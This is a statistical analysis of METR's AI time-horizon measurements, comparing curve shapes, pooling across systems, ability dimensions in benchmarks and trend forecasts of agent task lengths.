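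If the errors in any two systems' estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 14 estimates is only about as precise as the average of two independent ones. The agreement is still good evidence that success on METR's tasks falls more gradually than an exponential, because the shape is significantly below 1 for each system separately. It is much weaker evidence about other sets of tasks.

The pattern was visible before Hamilton's analysis. At the 50% point, on a logarithmic time scale, a Weibull curve with shape $\kappa$ is as steep as a log-logistic curve with slope $1.39\kappa$. A constant failure rate ($\kappa = 1$) therefore corresponds to a slope of about 1.39. The 14 slopes, which ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, were all lower and correspond to Weibull shapes of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. The human slope of 0.56 corresponds to a shape of 0.40, close to Hamilton's 0.37.

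### Two curves that fit equally well

Once the exponential is rejected, the remaining candidates are the Weibull and the log-logistic. Hamilton compared them with BIC, which favoured the Weibull for seven AI systems and the log-logistic for the other seven. Both curves have two parameters, so BIC selected whichever fitted better. Fitting all the systems together slightly favoured the log-logistic. METR later found that the two curves predicted results on held-out task families about equally well.

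An even split is unsurprising with this much data. If the true curve is the Weibull with a shape of 0.6, the best log-logistic curve has a slope of about 0.8 and stays close to the Weibull over most of the range. With 228 unrelated tasks, the size of METR's newer suite, the Weibull would fit better than the log-logistic only about three times in four. Raising this to 95% would take roughly 1,300 tasks.

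The curves diverge at high success rates, which matters to users who need high reliability. The table gives the longest task an AI system can complete at each success rate, assuming a 50% horizon of two hours, a Weibull shape of 0.6 and a log-logistic slope of 0.8.

| Required success rate | Exponential | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6 hours | 8.1 hours | 11.3 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
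| 80% | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 99.9% | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

The Weibull and log-logistic horizons differ by less than a fifth at an 80% success rate but by a factor of nearly four at 99%, and other parameter values can make the gap much larger. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one twentieth of the log-logistic's, and Hamilton puts the gap at tenfold to a hundredfold for very high success rates. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons.

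Neither curve gives a reliable estimate of the 99.9% horizon. METR's shortest tasks last about a second, so the Weibull figure extrapolates to tasks shorter than any METR used. The choice of curve matters much less for METR's headline results because, as a comment on *How to game the METR plot* points out, many different curves give the same exponential growth in 50% horizons.

#### How many easy tasks would decide it

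An evaluator could tell the curves apart by testing an AI system on many tasks short enough that the log-logistic curve predicts a 1% failure rate. If the Weibull's 99% horizon is one twentieth of the log-logistic's, as in Ord's figure, and its shape is 0.6, the Weibull predicts about $20^{0.6} \approx 6$ times as many failures, or about 6%. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 70 unrelated tasks to distinguish 6% from 1% with 80% power. With the smaller gap in the table, the Weibull predicts only 2.2%, and the same test needs between 600 and 700 tasks.

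Separating the curves at higher reliability takes far more tasks. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 where failure rates are around 0.01%. This is about right if the two predicted failure rates differ by a factor of five, since distinguishing 0.05% from 0.01% takes about 11,000 tasks.

METR's suite has 66 very short tasks, close to the number needed for the easiest of these comparisons, but they come from only five families, so the effective sample is much smaller. The calculation also treats each curve's prediction as fixed, whereas an analyst who adds easy tasks would refit both curves. The log-logistic curve can then accommodate extra failures by becoming shallower, so the analyst also needs enough medium-length tasks to constrain the rest of the curve.

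The easy tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% of them are broken or scored incorrectly, even a perfect agent appears to fail 2% of the time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. That number is plausible because if an agent completes 300 unrelated tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%.

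### Constant failure rates that look like declining ones

METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths, and those tasks can also differ in difficulty, so even a perfectly measured curve would not show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task.

Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within every task, but half of the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. On 30-minute tasks, the agent completes half of the hard ones and 96% of the easy ones, for an average of 73%. On four-hour tasks, it completes almost none of the hard ones and 71% of the easy ones, for an average of 36%. In relative terms, increasing the length from zero to 30 minutes reduces the success rate by 27%, but increasing it from 4 hours to 4.5 hours reduces it by only 4.5%. The failure rate appears to decline sharply because nearly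 all the remaining successes at four hours are on easy tasks, not because the agent is becoming more reliable.

Statisticians have known about this effect for decades. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits Proschan with showing in 1963 that mixing populations with constant hazards produces a declining hazard. Ord raised the possibility in a 2025 footnote but doesn't return to it in his February 2026 post.

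Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out exactly which curves can arise this way. The argument is easiest to follow for a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. Let $r$ be a task's constant failure rate, so that the probability of success is $e^{-rt}$, and suppose the rates vary across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean $1/h$. The average success at length $t$ is

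$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,h e^{-hr}\,dr=\frac{h}{h+t}=\frac{1}{1+t/h}$$

which is exactly METR's curve. For other slopes, Zhao uses a theorem of Bernstein's. A curve that starts at 1 is an average of constant-rate curves if it is completely monotone, which means that it falls, the fall slows down, the slowing itself slows down, and so on through all its derivatives. Every log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less has this property, and so does every Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less. Hamilton's fitted Weibull curves are therefore all compatible with a constant failure rate in every task.

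A fitted Weibull shape below 1 is also compatible with rising failure rates within tasks. Zhao gives each task a Weibull curve with its own difficulty and a common shape, $\gamma$. The average over tasks can be a Weibull curve with shape $\kappa$ whenever $\gamma$ is at least $\kappa$. A fitted shape of 0.6 thus shows only that $\gamma$ is 0.6 or more, so failure rates within tasks could be declining, constant or rising. In one simulation, Zhao set $\gamma$ to 1, which makes failure rates within tasks constant, and let difficulty vary widely between tasks. A Weibull fit to single runs gave a shape of 0.53, which an analyst following Hamilton's method would have wrongly reported as a steep decline.

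Even if we ignore this problem, the fitted curves don't always suggest a declining failure rate. Zhao's log-logistic fits to METR's older data have slopes above 1 for 15 of 32 AI systems, including o3 (1.07) and GPT-5 (1.11), although he gives no intervals for them. With a slope above 1, the failure rate first rises with task length and then falls. Fitting a single Weibull curve rules out this pattern in advance, because its failure rate can't both rise and fall.

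#### How much tasks of equal length differ

Mixing matters because tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for AI systems. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gave each task its own difficulty, centred on the value predicted from its length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length. When Moss averaged over the full range of difficulty, the horizon fell to 48 seconds, because the hard tasks lowered average success more than the easy ones raised it.

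The size of this spread is uncertain. A statistician who works with METR commented that a similar analysis had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, rather than several times shorter. The results probably differ because Moss included tasks whose human times are only estimates. Errors in those estimates make tasks of supposedly equal length look more different than they are.

Mixing could also explain why the fitted shape is lower for people (0.37) than for AI systems (0.6). The results for one AI system combine tasks of different difficulty, while the human results also combine people of different ability, and more variation lowers the fitted shape. Ord made this point about the human curve in 2025. It is a serious objection to Hamilton's suggestion that people correct their errors better, which may be true but can't be inferred from the difference in shape alone.

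#### Low power and missing information

The comparison between the Weibull and log-logistic curves has low power. They make different predictions, so the noncentrality $\lambda$ grows with every new task, and enough tasks would distinguish the two curves.

Running more tasks once each cannot settle the shape within tasks. Suppose one analyst believes that all tasks are equally difficult for their length and that the failure rate within each declines with a shape of 0.6. Another believes that the failure rate within each task is constant and that difficulty varies across tasks in a way that produces the same average curve. With one run per task, the two explanations give every possible set of results the same probability. The likelihood ratio is always 1 and $\lambda$ is zero at any sample size, so a 5% test has 5% power whether there are 200 tasks or a million. Statisticians say that $\gamma$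 is not identifiable from such data, meaning that no amount of it would determine $\gamma$.

An evaluator with low power can run more tasks of the same kind, but one whose parameter is not identifiable has to collect a different kind of data or add an assumption. Low power can be recognized from a wide confidence interval, but there may be no such sign when a parameter is not identifiable. The Weibull shape $\kappa$ has a good estimate and a narrow interval, so an evaluator who mistakes it for $\gamma$ may not notice the error.

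The average curve is enough to predict the success rate on a new task of a given length from the same pool, so the mistake is harmless for that purpose. Judging whether an agent that has worked well for an hour is now safer to leave alone requires knowing the shape of the curve within individual tasks.

### What pairs of runs reveal

Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information, because every run faces the same difficulty. If each task has a constant failure rate and runs are independent, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as to succeed once on a two-hour task with the same failure rate, since both require two hours of work without a failure. This holds for every level of difficulty, so it also holds on average.

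In the example with half hard and half easy tasks, the agent succeeds in both of two runs on 6% of hard one-hour tasks and 84% of easy ones, or 45% overall, which is also its success rate on single runs of two-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally difficult for their length, the chance of two successes on a one-hour task would be 34%, the square of the 58% single-run rate.

The same reasoning works when the failure rate changes. If task $i$ has difficulty $z_i$, one run succeeds with probability $e^{-z_i t^\gamma}$ and both runs succeed with probability

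$$\left(e^{-z_i t^\gamma}\right)^2=e^{-2z_i t^\gamma}=e^{-z_i\left(2^{1/\gamma}t\right)^\gamma}$$

Requiring two successes therefore has the same effect as multiplying task length by $2^{1/\gamma}$. The multiplier is 2 if the failure rate is constant, more than 2 if it declines and less than 2 if it rises. An analyst can estimate the multiplier by plotting the rates of one success and of two successes against task length and measuring the horizontal distance between the curves. Extra runs can therefore be essential for estimating the multiplier, even if they add little to an estimate of average ability.

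#### The results on METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to METR's older and newer public datasets. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon in METR's March 2026 results, the estimated multiplier is about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.9. This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord concluded. Across hundreds of combinations of AI system and analysis method, no 95% interval for the multiplier lies entirely above 2. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect declining rates, not evidence against them.

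The evidence for rising rates is strongest for the leading systems, defined by Zhao as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. In the main analysis, the interval lies entirely below 2 for all five leading systems in the older data and for nine of ten in the newer data. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the horizon at which four runs all succeed was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Constant failure rates would make it four times shorter. This is a useful check on the method, but it uses the same runs.

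Runs of the same task may not be independent. If a server problem spoils several runs that started together, their excess agreement will look like a rising failure rate. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, with start times at least an hour apart. All five intervals in the older data stayed below 2. In the newer data, only five leading systems had enough such pairs, and three of their intervals stayed below 2. Claude Opus 4.6's interval now reached 2.1.

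Zhao also compared agreement within batches to agreement between batches and found no clear difference, but this check has very low power. In simulations where runs in the same batch had an extra correlation of 0.1, the check detected it only 5% to 13% of the time. The pairs from different batches therefore protect against this correlation better than the check does, although they don't remove a correlation that persists from one batch to the next.

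The newer results also depend on how METR obtained the human times. None of the ten leading systems had an interval entirely below 2 when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, and none of six did when he used only tasks with estimated times. Smaller samples widen the intervals, so lower power may account for some of this, but the typical estimates also moved closer to 2. Random errors in the human times probably don't explain the apparent rise, because the usual kind of error pushes the multiplier up, toward a declining rate.

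#### What the method has to assume

Pairs of runs identify the shape only under assumptions, and METR's data cannot confirm most of them. The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks. It may not be, because tasks of different lengths come from different sources, and a change in the mix can bias the result in either direction. The number of runs per task must not depend on the results in a way that changes with task length. METR's log-logistic curve must also describe the average success rate well. Zhao shows that his test of direction doesn't require a Weibull curve within tasks, but it still needs this average curve. When he tried a flexible curve instead, all the intervals included a multiplier of 2 and were too wide to be informative.

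Triples of runs allow a partial check of the model. If it is correct, the distance between the curves for one and three successes should give the same $\gamma$ as the distance for pairs. The two estimates differed significantly for 5 of 20 AI systems in the newer data and 3 of 31 in the older data. About one in 20 should differ by chance, so the model seems to describe some systems poorly.

Finally, $\gamma$ can be interpreted as a change during a task only if a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. METR never ran the same task at two lengths, so its data cannot test this assumption. Without it, a multiplier below 2 could also arise because long tasks contain harder steps, making their difficulty for an AI system grow faster than the time people need for them. This could happen even if the agent is no more likely to fail in the last minute of a task than in the first. Zhao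 suggests separating the two explanations by cutting one long task into nested portions, such as its first 15, 30 and 60 minutes, and running each portion several times.

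## One curve for all AI systems or one for each

The analyses so far fitted a separate curve to each AI system. But METR's results cover more than 20 systems that attempted largely the same tasks, so an analyst can also assume that the systems have something in common and estimate it from all of their results. The simplest candidate is the slope. METR's standard model gives each system $j$ its own horizon $h_j$ and slope $\beta_j$. The shared-slope model is nested in it and sets every $\beta_j$ to the same value $\beta$. For the 26 systems in Nguyen and Fithian's data, the standard model has 52 parameters and the shared-slope model has 27.

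A likelihood ratio test is a poor way to make this choice. With 25 extra parameters, the 5% threshold for $W$ is about 37.7, and 80% power requires a noncentrality of about 23, compared with 7.85 for one parameter. If only one system has an unusual slope, and testing that system alone would detect it 80% of the time, a joint test of all the slopes would detect it about 28% of the time.

METR instead compared how well the curves predicted results on left-out task families. The shared slope had the lowest error of all the curves it tried, on both squared error and a likelihood-based score. METR also tried moving each system's slope only part of the way to the average, and predictions kept improving as the slopes got closer to it.

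Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with the task families split into five groups. They combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting tasks and families to get 12 scores, and the shared slope did better on 11. The exception depends only on where each system's 50% horizon lies and gives every task equal weight. All 12 scores are computed from the same predictions of the same runs, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons would be.

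### What a shared slope cannot express

On the logistic curve, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by $(1/4)^{1/\beta_j}$, so the ratio between them depends only on the slope $\beta_j$. The shared-slope model therefore gives every system the same ratio, and it cannot represent one system as unusually reliable on easy tasks, or another as unusually erratic, whatever the data look like.

The choice between a shared slope and a separate one makes a large difference for Claude Opus 4.6. With its own slope of about 0.60, the system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth as long. METR's figures for the shared slope, about 0.84, imply horizons of about 8 hours 20 minutes and 95 minutes, almost a fifth as long. Either Opus 4.6 is less reliable than other systems would be at its level, or METR's data don't determine its slope well.

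A rough calculation suggests the data are too weak to tell whether the slopes differ. Suppose Opus 4.6 has a true slope of 0.84 and a 50% horizon of 8 hours 20 minutes, and attempts 228 unrelated tasks once each, with lengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours. The standard error of its estimated slope is then about 0.15, compared with about 0.10 for a system with a horizon in the middle of the range. The error is larger for Opus 4.6 because few of the tasks are longer than its horizon, so the data contain little information about how fast its success rate falls beyond that point. With a standard error of 0.15, a test at the 5% significance level would detect a slope difference of 0.24 only about 36% of the time. If overlap between tasks reduces the effective sample to the 79 families, the power falls to about 15%.

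Errors in the human times also flatten the curves. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the times it estimated without a timed attempt are within a factor of four. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes with its own slope, and to 7 hours 51 minutes with the shared slope. The two estimates then nearly agree, and Opus 4.6's own slope rises to about 0.77, so much of its apparent unreliability may come from errors in the task lengths. But the correction is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

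### Partial pooling

An analyst can also choose something between separate slopes and a single one. Suppose the true slopes vary around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and system $j$'s own estimate $b_j$ has standard error $s_j$. If both kinds of variation are normal, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

$$\hat\beta_j=w_jb_j+(1-w_j)\mu,\qquad w_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_j^2}$$

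This is called partial pooling. The estimate for a system with plenty of data stays roughly the same, while the estimate for a system with little data moves most of the way to the average. If $\tau$ is zero, every system gets the shared slope, and if $\tau$ is very large, each system keeps its own.

For example, let the average slope be 0.85 and $\tau$ be 0.10. Two systems both have an estimated slope of 0.60 and a 50% horizon of ten hours, but one slope is much better measured:

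| Standard error of the system's own slope | Weight on its own slope | Partially pooled slope | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 71 minutes |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 106 minutes |

With separate slopes, both 80% horizons would be 60 minutes, and with a shared slope, both would be 117 minutes.

METR's finding that complete pooling predicted best suggests that the slopes vary less than the error in measuring them, and it does not show that they are equal. If the true slopes differ at all, partial pooling with the right $\tau$ should predict better on average than a single slope, but the advantage can be too small to notice. The expected squared error of a slope is $\tau^2$ with complete pooling, $s^2$ with no pooling and $\tau^2s^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ with partial pooling. If $\tau$ is 0.05 and $s$ is 0.15, these are 0.0025, 0.0225 and 0.00225. Partial pooling is then only 10%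 better than a single slope, and cross-validation on 79 task families could easily miss that. Yet most slopes would lie between 0.75 and 0.95, which puts 80% horizons anywhere from 16% to 23% of the 50% horizons.

Partial pooling also has a drawback for safety work, where the unusual system is often the one that matters. If a system's true slope is 0.60 but its standard error is 0.20, the pooled estimate will average 0.80. Reporting only the pooled estimate would make an erratic system look almost normal, so the system's own estimate and interval are worth reporting as well.

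#### A penalty that pulled towards zero

Until March 2026, METR's standard analysis also mistakenly pulled the slopes towards zero instead of towards their average. The software subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$ from the log-likelihood. In Bayesian terms, this treats zero as the most plausible slope before seeing the data. A slope of zero would mean that AI systems are as likely to complete a day-long task as a one-minute task.

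The penalty made every curve too shallow. The effect on a system's horizon depends on where most of its data are. Suppose a strong system is known to complete 80% of one-hour tasks, but there is little data on longer ones. With a slope of 0.85, its 50% horizon is $4^{1/0.85}$, or 5.1 hours. If a penalty lowers the slope to 0.75, the horizon becomes 6.3 hours, because the shallower curve falls from 80% to 50% over a wider range of task lengths. For weak systems, most of the data are on tasks longer than the horizon, so a shallower curve tends to make the 50% horizon shorter.

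METR found that correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. Earlier systems' 50% horizons changed less, though some of their 80% horizons changed more. A 20% error is well inside the published intervals, but the errors in the 50% horizons were largest for the newest systems, so they slightly exaggerated recent progress.

### How a shared curve revealed a flat stretch

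Sharing parameters can also allow a more complicated curve. METR suggested replacing the logistic curve with a monotone spline, a flexible curve that is made of smoothly joined pieces and never rises as tasks get longer, but thought it had too few tasks. When METR later gave each system its own spline, with 15 joins, these splines did not beat the shared-slope logistic curve in cross-validation.

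Nguyen and Fithian thought these splines probably failed because they were separate, and fitted one spline to all 26 systems:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the system's ability, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI systems. Because $f$ is the same for every system and has only four interior joins, it adds few parameters to the whole analysis, whereas separate splines add several for each system. This model beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 scores.

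The spline rises steadily except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. The new model changed the estimates most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and moved some of those estimates outside METR's 95% intervals.

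No single system's results would have established this. For most systems, the interval for the improvement in prediction includes zero, and the evidence emerges only when all 26 are combined. Suppose, for example, that a flat stretch shifts each system's results by one standard error. A test at the 5% level would detect the shift 17% of the time using one system, and 81% of the time using the average of eight systems with independent errors.

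But the systems share their tasks, so their errors are partly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the power with eight systems is only 27%, and it stays below 30% no matter how many systems the analyst adds. Pooling therefore works well for describing how difficulty varies across METR's 228 tasks, but evaluators would need new task families to learn whether software tasks in general have the same flat stretch.

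Nguyen and Fithian's second model, which also beat the logistic curve on all 12 scores, uses partial pooling for the tasks. It gives each task its own difficulty, as Moss's model does, and estimates that difficulty from every system's runs on the task and the average for tasks of the same length. It also gives each family a common effect and allows repeated runs to agree more often than independent runs would.

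Surprisingly, after rescaling, the abilities from this second model match METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2$ = 0.996), and more closely than the model's own horizons do. A straight line seems to average out the flat stretch, so METR's chart may track general ability on its tasks better than it tracks the length of task a system can complete.

### How many abilities a few systems can reveal

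Each of these models describes an AI system's ability with a single number. Whether to add a second number is another choice between nested models, for which the sample size is mainly the number of systems. Ho and colleagues used one number in their combined scale for simplicity. The scale predicts most scores well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

Epoch AI, the research group that maintains an index based on this scale, supports the choice with correlations among 17 benchmarks. The median rank correlation is 0.73, and it is nearly as high between benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as within a category (0.79). The difference could still reflect some more specific abilities.

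Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between systems, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component is general ability and accounts for about half the variation. Systems score high on the second if they are good at using computers and working through long tasks but weak at vision and hard mathematics. The five systems that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

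Epoch AI used parallel analysis to judge whether each component was real, comparing its size with the sizes of components found in random data. The second component was only "borderline significant". An analyst who applied the test strictly might have dropped it, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on agents, which makes it hard to dismiss as noise. However, this interpretation came after the results were known, and the analysis filled in missing scores using the most similar systems, which could exaggerate the resemblance between systems from the same developer.

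#### Why the tests often stop at one

Parallel analysis can easily miss a second ability when the first is dominant. On standardised scores, the sizes of the components add up to the number of benchmarks. If there are ten benchmarks and the first component accounts for 75% of the variation, its size is 7.5 and the other nine share only 2.5. In random data from 156 systems, the second-largest component has a size of about 1.3, so a real second component must account for more than half of the remaining variation to pass the test. With 20 systems, the random component has a size of about 1.8, and the real one must account for almost three quarters.

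*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 systems on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor (an ability inferred from correlated scores), which explained 75% of the variance. Some versions of parallel analysis have lower thresholds for later factors, but with ten highly correlated benchmarks, this result is weak evidence against a second ability.

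Other studies have kept more than one factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis keeps up to three, and the number of factors that predicts best varies between settings. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that two studies from 2023 also disagreed, with one finding three factors and the other only one.

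The answer also depends on which systems are in the sample. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor often reflects only the size of the AI systems, since larger systems do better at nearly everything. A model that explicitly included size fitted leaderboard results better and no longer had a dominant factor. If Kearns is right, a sample that runs from very small to very large systems will make one ability look sufficient, even if systems of similar size have quite different strengths.

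#### Eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of criterion matters. They fitted models with one to four abilities to 134 AI systems' responses to 5,055 questions from eight safety benchmarks. For cross-validation, they left out whole systems and scored the models' predictions of those systems' answers.

| Number of abilities | AIC | BIC | Gain in held-out log-likelihood from the last ability added |
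|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 552,807 | 582,104 | |
| 2 | 526,926 | 570,869 | 14,718 |
| 3 | 514,439 | 573,025 | 6,794 |
| 4 | 509,751 | 582,976 | 2,286 |

BIC selects two abilities, while AIC and the held-out score are still improving at four. The gains shrink after three, the number Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, though they consider it well established only that there are at least two.

The number of abilities BIC selects also depends on what counts as an observation. Each new ability adds about 5,050 parameters, one for nearly every question. If the sample size is the 134 systems, the penalty for these parameters is about 24,800. The second ability raises twice the log-likelihood by about 36,000, but the third raises it by only 22,600, so BIC selects two abilities. If the sample size is the 677,000 individual responses, the penalty is about 67,900, and BIC selects only one.

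Keeping only one ability here would hide a safety problem. The first of the three abilities is strictness in refusing requests. Systems that score well on two of the tests of refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on a test of answering harmless requests that only look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). The second ability, truthfulness, is almost unrelated to strictness. With a single safety score, a developer could raise a system's result on some benchmarks by making it refuse more of everything.

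The same study also had to choose between equal and separate slopes, but for questions instead of AI systems. A question with a steep slope separates safer systems from less safe ones sharply. The likelihood ratio test rejected equal slopes on all eight benchmarks. AIC also selected separate slopes on all eight, but BIC selected equal slopes on seven. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, separate slopes raised $W$ by about 3.9 per extra parameter. With this many parameters, a 5% test requires an increase of only about 1.1 per parameter, while AIC requires 2 and BIC about 5.1. The large-sample theory behind the test is doubtful when there are more slopes than systems, but the result is far above the test's threshold. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute BIC's result to its penalty, which is reasonable because the fitted slopes differ by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark.

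#### Power with 29 systems

Few of these studies calculate how often they would detect a second ability. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) did so in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in eight subject areas. Their 29 AI systems were too few for a standard factor analysis of the 428 usable questions, so they used four simpler statistics and simulated how each behaves at this sample size.

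The simulations divided the subject areas into two or three groups, each with its own ability. The best statistic, which measures how strongly questions from the same subject cluster together, detected the separate abilities in 79% of datasets when their correlation was 0.8. At 0.9, it detected two abilities in 37% of datasets and three in 33%. In the real data, the statistic was 3.5%, close to the 3.1% average for a single ability and below the 4.2% needed for detection. With 29 systems, evaluators can therefore probably rule out clearly separate abilities for these groups of subjects, but not ones that are nearly the same.

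A less powerful statistic, the median correlation between systems' scores in different subjects, did show a difference. It was 0.43, lower than in all but 0.6% of the datasets simulated with one ability. If there were two or three abilities distinct enough to explain such a low correlation, the clustering statistic would almost certainly have detected them too. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subject scores don't measure separate abilities, although systems' rankings vary somewhat between subjects. One possible explanation is that each subject has its own small peculiarity, but the simulations did not include that case.

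## Fitting trends to a dozen AI systems

Studies of the pace of AI progress have even fewer systems, because the trend includes only those that set a record when they came out. METR's original trend line, through the logarithms of 12 horizons, fits very well ($R^2$ of at least 0.96) and implies that horizons double every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues considered curves that bend upward or level off, but thought that with only 12 systems such curves were "more likely to overfit than to give accurate predictions". They also noticed that o3 lay significantly above the line and that growth looked faster from 2024, but left testing for a change of slope to future work.

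METR started with an even shorter record. Its exploratory trend, which began with GPT-4 in 2023, had a doubling time of about six months, but the 2024 systems alone gave about three months. METR then wrote 66 very short tasks so that it could include GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If the scatter around the trend is the same throughout, the slope fitted to all 12 systems has one eighth the standard error of the slope fitted to the seven systems from 2024 and 2025. This gain in precision depends on assuming that the pace never changed.

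### What the first 12 systems could show

Epoch AI lists METR's horizon for each system, so the test that METR postponed can be run. An analyst in spring 2025 who allowed the slope to change once, at the start of 2024, would have found that the doubling time fell from 7.6 months to 4.7 months, with a likelihood ratio statistic $W$ of about 5. An exact test for regression gives a p-value of about 0.06, while the chi-square approximation gives 0.03. AIC and BIC would both have selected the change of slope, AICc would have been nearly the same for both models, and the exact test would not have rejected the straight line at the 5% level. Even the p-value of 0.06 slightly overstates the evidence for a change, because METR singled out 2024 after seeing the horizons.

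If horizons had been doubling every seven months, the test would have detected a 1.5-fold speed-up only about 40% of the time. It would have reached 80% power for a speed-up of about 1.8-fold. METR was therefore right that the evidence for a faster trend was weak. The next four record-setting systems can help answer the separate question of whether the straight line was the better forecast. The table shows forecasts from the first 12 systems, in minutes.

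| System | Released | One line through all 12 | Slope changes in 2024 | Line through 2024–25 systems only | METR's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 70 | 110 | 140 | 110 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 75 | 125 | 170 | 137 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 110 | 205 | 315 | 162 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 110 | 210 | 325 | 289 |

The single line's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.9, and always too low. The line through the seven recent systems was typically off by a factor of 1.4, and the line with a change of slope by 1.2. The four systems were tested on the same tasks, so they are not independent checks, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes. Still, the extra parameter that METR feared would overfit improved the forecasts substantially. This is the situation described earlier, in which a parameter is worth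 estimating for prediction before a 5% test can reliably detect it.

Leaving out a change of slope also distorts a forecast more than a description of the past, because the error grows every year. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if they had overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, an AI system would reach a one-month horizon only 0.6 years later than they forecast. If the true doubling time were twice their estimate, the delay would be 4.8 years.

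### Equal scores and different futures

A year later there were more systems, but analysts still could not settle the shape of the trend. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four trends in ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. Their ELPD-LOO scores differed by at most about 6 points on METR's newer data and about 3 on all of its data. The forecasts differed by years:

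| Trend in ability | Mean date of one-month horizon | Mean date of 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

The S-curve almost never reached either threshold. Moss adds that all these intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

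A tie is little evidence for the straight line, because the scores would be nearly tied even if the quadratic were true. Moss's dates imply that horizons would double about five times a year by late 2028 under the quadratic, compared with 2.8 times a year under the straight line. But the two curves differ little over the period already observed. Over three years of data, a quadratic with this much acceleration departs from the best straight line by about a fifth of a doubling in the middle and two fifths at the ends. This is less than the scatter of METR's first 12 horizons around their line, which was more than half a doubling.

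The score is also poorly suited to this comparison because, when the analyst leaves out one result, the system's many other results still determine its estimated ability almost regardless of the trend. The trend would matter much more if the analyst left out whole systems, starting with the newest.

A tie therefore barely changes the odds between the trends. Giving equal weight to the three rising trends puts the average date for the 125-year horizon around the end of 2030, with a plausible range from mid-2028 to late 2033. Reporting only the straight line would remove the first three years of that range, which a safety planner has most reason to worry about.

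A METR researcher replied that some of the shapes would fit the full record since 2019 badly, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly upward-curving power law would fit best. When Moss added the older systems, the scores moved closer together. The older systems also produced a visible kink, which no smooth curve follows well. Moss did not fit a line with a break, the shape suggested by the kink, partly because each fit takes a long time to run.

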